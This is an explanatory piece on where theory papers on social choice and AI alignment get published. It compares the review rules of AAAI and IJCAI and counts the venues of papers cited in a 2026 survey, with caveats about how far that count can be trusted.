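AAAI also runs the New Faculty Highlights programme, in which early-career researchers give talks of 20 to 30 minutes surveying their work so far. Applicants for 2027 must have finished a PhD in 2019 or later and started their first faculty post, or an equivalent job in industry, between 2024 and 2026. They submit a CV, a cover letter and a one-page statement describing the work they would cover. The organisers choose speakers based on their track record and how promising their plans are, and invite them to write an article for *AI Magazine*.

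This gives theorists a second audience for a theorem already published at another conference. Micha's one-page summary in the AAAI 2025 proceedings, which covers results by Ge and colleagues, fits the format, although a search found no record of its programme. It wasn't part of the alignment track, whose papers appear in a different issue of the proceedings. Whichever programme it was in, the summary isn't a second acceptance of the theorems, so a count of papers by title should exclude it.

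### Theory at IJCAI

IJCAI has no alignment track. Its 2026 conference, held jointly with the European conference ECAI in Bremen, had special tracks on human-centred AI, social good, critical technologies, health and robotics. A paper on voting axioms would go to the main track, whose subject areas include game theory and economic paradigms as well as multi-agent systems. A search found no call for papers for 2027.

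| | AAAI 2027, main track | AAAI 2027, alignment track | IJCAI 2026, main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Named as an accepted contribution | Covered only by "new perspective/analysis" | Not mentioned, but correctness is a criterion |
| Experiments | One way to support a claim | Two of the five criteria favour them | Not mentioned in the criteria |
| Early rejection without a reply | Yes | No date listed | Yes |
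| Main text | 7 pages | 7 pages | 7 pages |

IJCAI judges papers on novelty, correctness, clarity, significance, potential impact and presentation. None of these criteria requires an experiment, so IJCAI's written criteria are more open to pure theory than those of AAAI's alignment track. As at AAAI, though, two unenthusiastic reviews in the first phase are enough for rejection, and the authors cannot respond to them.

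IJCAI has an unusual rule that authors must disclose any rejection from another peer-reviewed conference in the previous 12 months and upload the rejected version with its reviews. They may add a letter responding to those reviews. IJCAI's reviewers see this material only after submitting their own reviews. The organisers then encourage them to check whether the authors have corrected factual errors, and to reject the paper if they haven't. A theorist therefore can't count on IJCAI reviewers missing an error that AAAI reviewers found in a proof. Ignoring an unreasonable request for experiments is less risky, because the check is for factual errors.

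In 2026, IJCAI also charged $100 per submission, but it waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had submitted another paper to the conference.

### Counting the papers in a 2026 survey

No conference publishes a list of its papers on social choice and alignment, so any count needs another starting point. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, which appeared in *SIGecom Exchanges* in June 2026, has 145 references. Many of them concern voting in general or the training of language models, so the count below includes a reference only if it meets two conditions:

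1. It is about aligning AI systems with people's preferences or values, or about methods for learning those preferences.
2. Its title uses an idea from social choice or game theory, or the survey cites it for one.

The rule excludes textbooks, general work on voting, papers on evaluating models, and papers that use AI to help groups make decisions, such as *Generative Social Choice*. A paper counts as main track if the survey names only its conference. The survey doesn't record which papers contain experiments, so the last column has a dash for any paper whose contents aren't described above.

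| Paper | Venue and year | Track or type | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* | NeurIPS 2020 | Main | Simulated data only |
| *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* | NeurIPS 2024 | Main | None |
| *Policy Aggregation* | NeurIPS 2024 | Main | – |
| *Distortion of AI Alignment* | NeurIPS 2025 | Main | – |
| *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | NeurIPS 2025 | Main | – |
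| *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | ICML 2024 | Main | Yes |
| *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | ICML 2024 | Main | – |
| *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* | ICML 2024 | Main | – |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | ICML 2024 | Main | – |
| *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* | ICML 2025 | Main | – |
| *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* | ICML 2024 | Position | None |
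| *Distributional Preference Learning* | ICLR 2024 | Main | Yes |
| *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* | ICLR 2025 | Main | – |
| *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment Under Loss-Based Rules* | ICLR 2026 | Main | None |
| *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* | ICLR 2026 | Main | Yes |
| *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* | AAAI 2017 | Senior Member Blue Sky | – |
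| *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* | AAAI 2026 | Main | – |
| *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* | AISTATS 2026 | Main | – |
| *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* | ICLR 2024 | Workshop | None |
| *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* | ICML 2024 | Workshop | – |
| *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* | 2026 | Workshop | – |
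| *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* | 2018 | Book chapter | – |
| *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* | *AI & Society*, 2020 | Journal | – |
| *AI Alignment and Social Choice* | 2023 | Preprint | – |
| *Direct Nash Optimization* | 2024 | Preprint | – |
| *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* | 2025 | Preprint | Yes |
| *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* | 2025 | Preprint | – |
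| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | 2025 | Preprint | – |
| *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* | 2025 | Preprint | – |
| *Differential Voting* | 2026 | Preprint | – |
| *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* | 2026 | Preprint | – |

AISTATS is a conference on AI and statistics. The totals, with the number of papers that share an author with the survey, are:

| Venue | Main track | Other | Total | Shares an author with the survey |
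|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| ICML | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| ICLR | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AAAI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AISTATS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IJCAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Workshops | – | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Journals and books | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Preprints | – | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 15 | 31 | 6 |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published 14 of the 16 main-track papers, 13 of them in 2024 or later. AAAI published one main-track paper, on distortion in linear social choice. The issue number in its citation matches the volume for game theory and economic paradigms, so it apparently appeared there. None of the 31 papers comes from AAAI's alignment track. The only IJCAI paper among all 145 references is a 2021 survey of distortion in voting generally.

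Of the nine papers with an entry in the last column, four report experiments with trained models, one uses only simulated data, and four have no experiments. Three of the four without experiments are in the main track or the position track of a machine learning conference. Nine papers are too few to estimate a rate, and they aren't a random sample of the 31.

Papers outside the three machine learning conferences can be just as relevant to RLHF. The AISTATS paper and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, for example, address the problem that a 60–40 split can come from people who all waver or from two groups with fixed, opposing views. A second answer from each person can separate these cases. In the simplest version, each person answers the same question twice, and the two answers match 52% of the time if everyone wavers and 100% of the time if views are fixed. Halpern and colleagues report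 that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to infer the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as favouring a response worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest.

### How far the totals can be trusted

One or more of the survey's authors co-wrote 16 of its 145 references and 6 of the 31 papers in the count. The overlap is greatest at NeurIPS, where Procaccia co-wrote four of the five papers. Without the survey authors' own papers, NeurIPS would have one main-track paper, compared with four each for ICML and ICLR. The count is therefore weak evidence of which of the three is friendliest to theorists.

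EC's count of zero also depends partly on how papers happened to be cited. Halpern and colleagues cite the 2026 journal version of *Generative Social Choice* instead of the EC version, though the paper falls outside the counting rule anyway. They also cite an EC 2026 paper on inferring preferences from response times, but it isn't counted because it concerns preferences in general.

Other choices about what to include would change the numbers slightly. Five references are borderline: that EC paper, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* from NeurIPS, *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* from ICML, and *Collective Constitutional AI* from a conference on fairness. Adding all five would raise NeurIPS and ICML to seven papers each and EC to one, while AAAI and IJCAI would stay the same.

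The survey is about combining preferences, so it leaves out much of the game theory, including *The Off-Switch Game*, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. A count based on a survey of cooperation or incentives might look quite different, and AAAI would probably do better. The survey was published in June, so it also leaves out papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026.

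The larger problem is that the count leaves out rejected papers, except perhaps among the eight preprints, which may have been rejected, awaiting a decision, or never submitted. We can't calculate acceptance rates from these totals without knowing how many papers each conference received. If theorists had sent 40 papers to the three machine learning conferences and two to AAAI's main track, the 14 acceptances at the machine learning conferences would be a rate of 35%, and the single acceptance at AAAI would be a rate of 50%.
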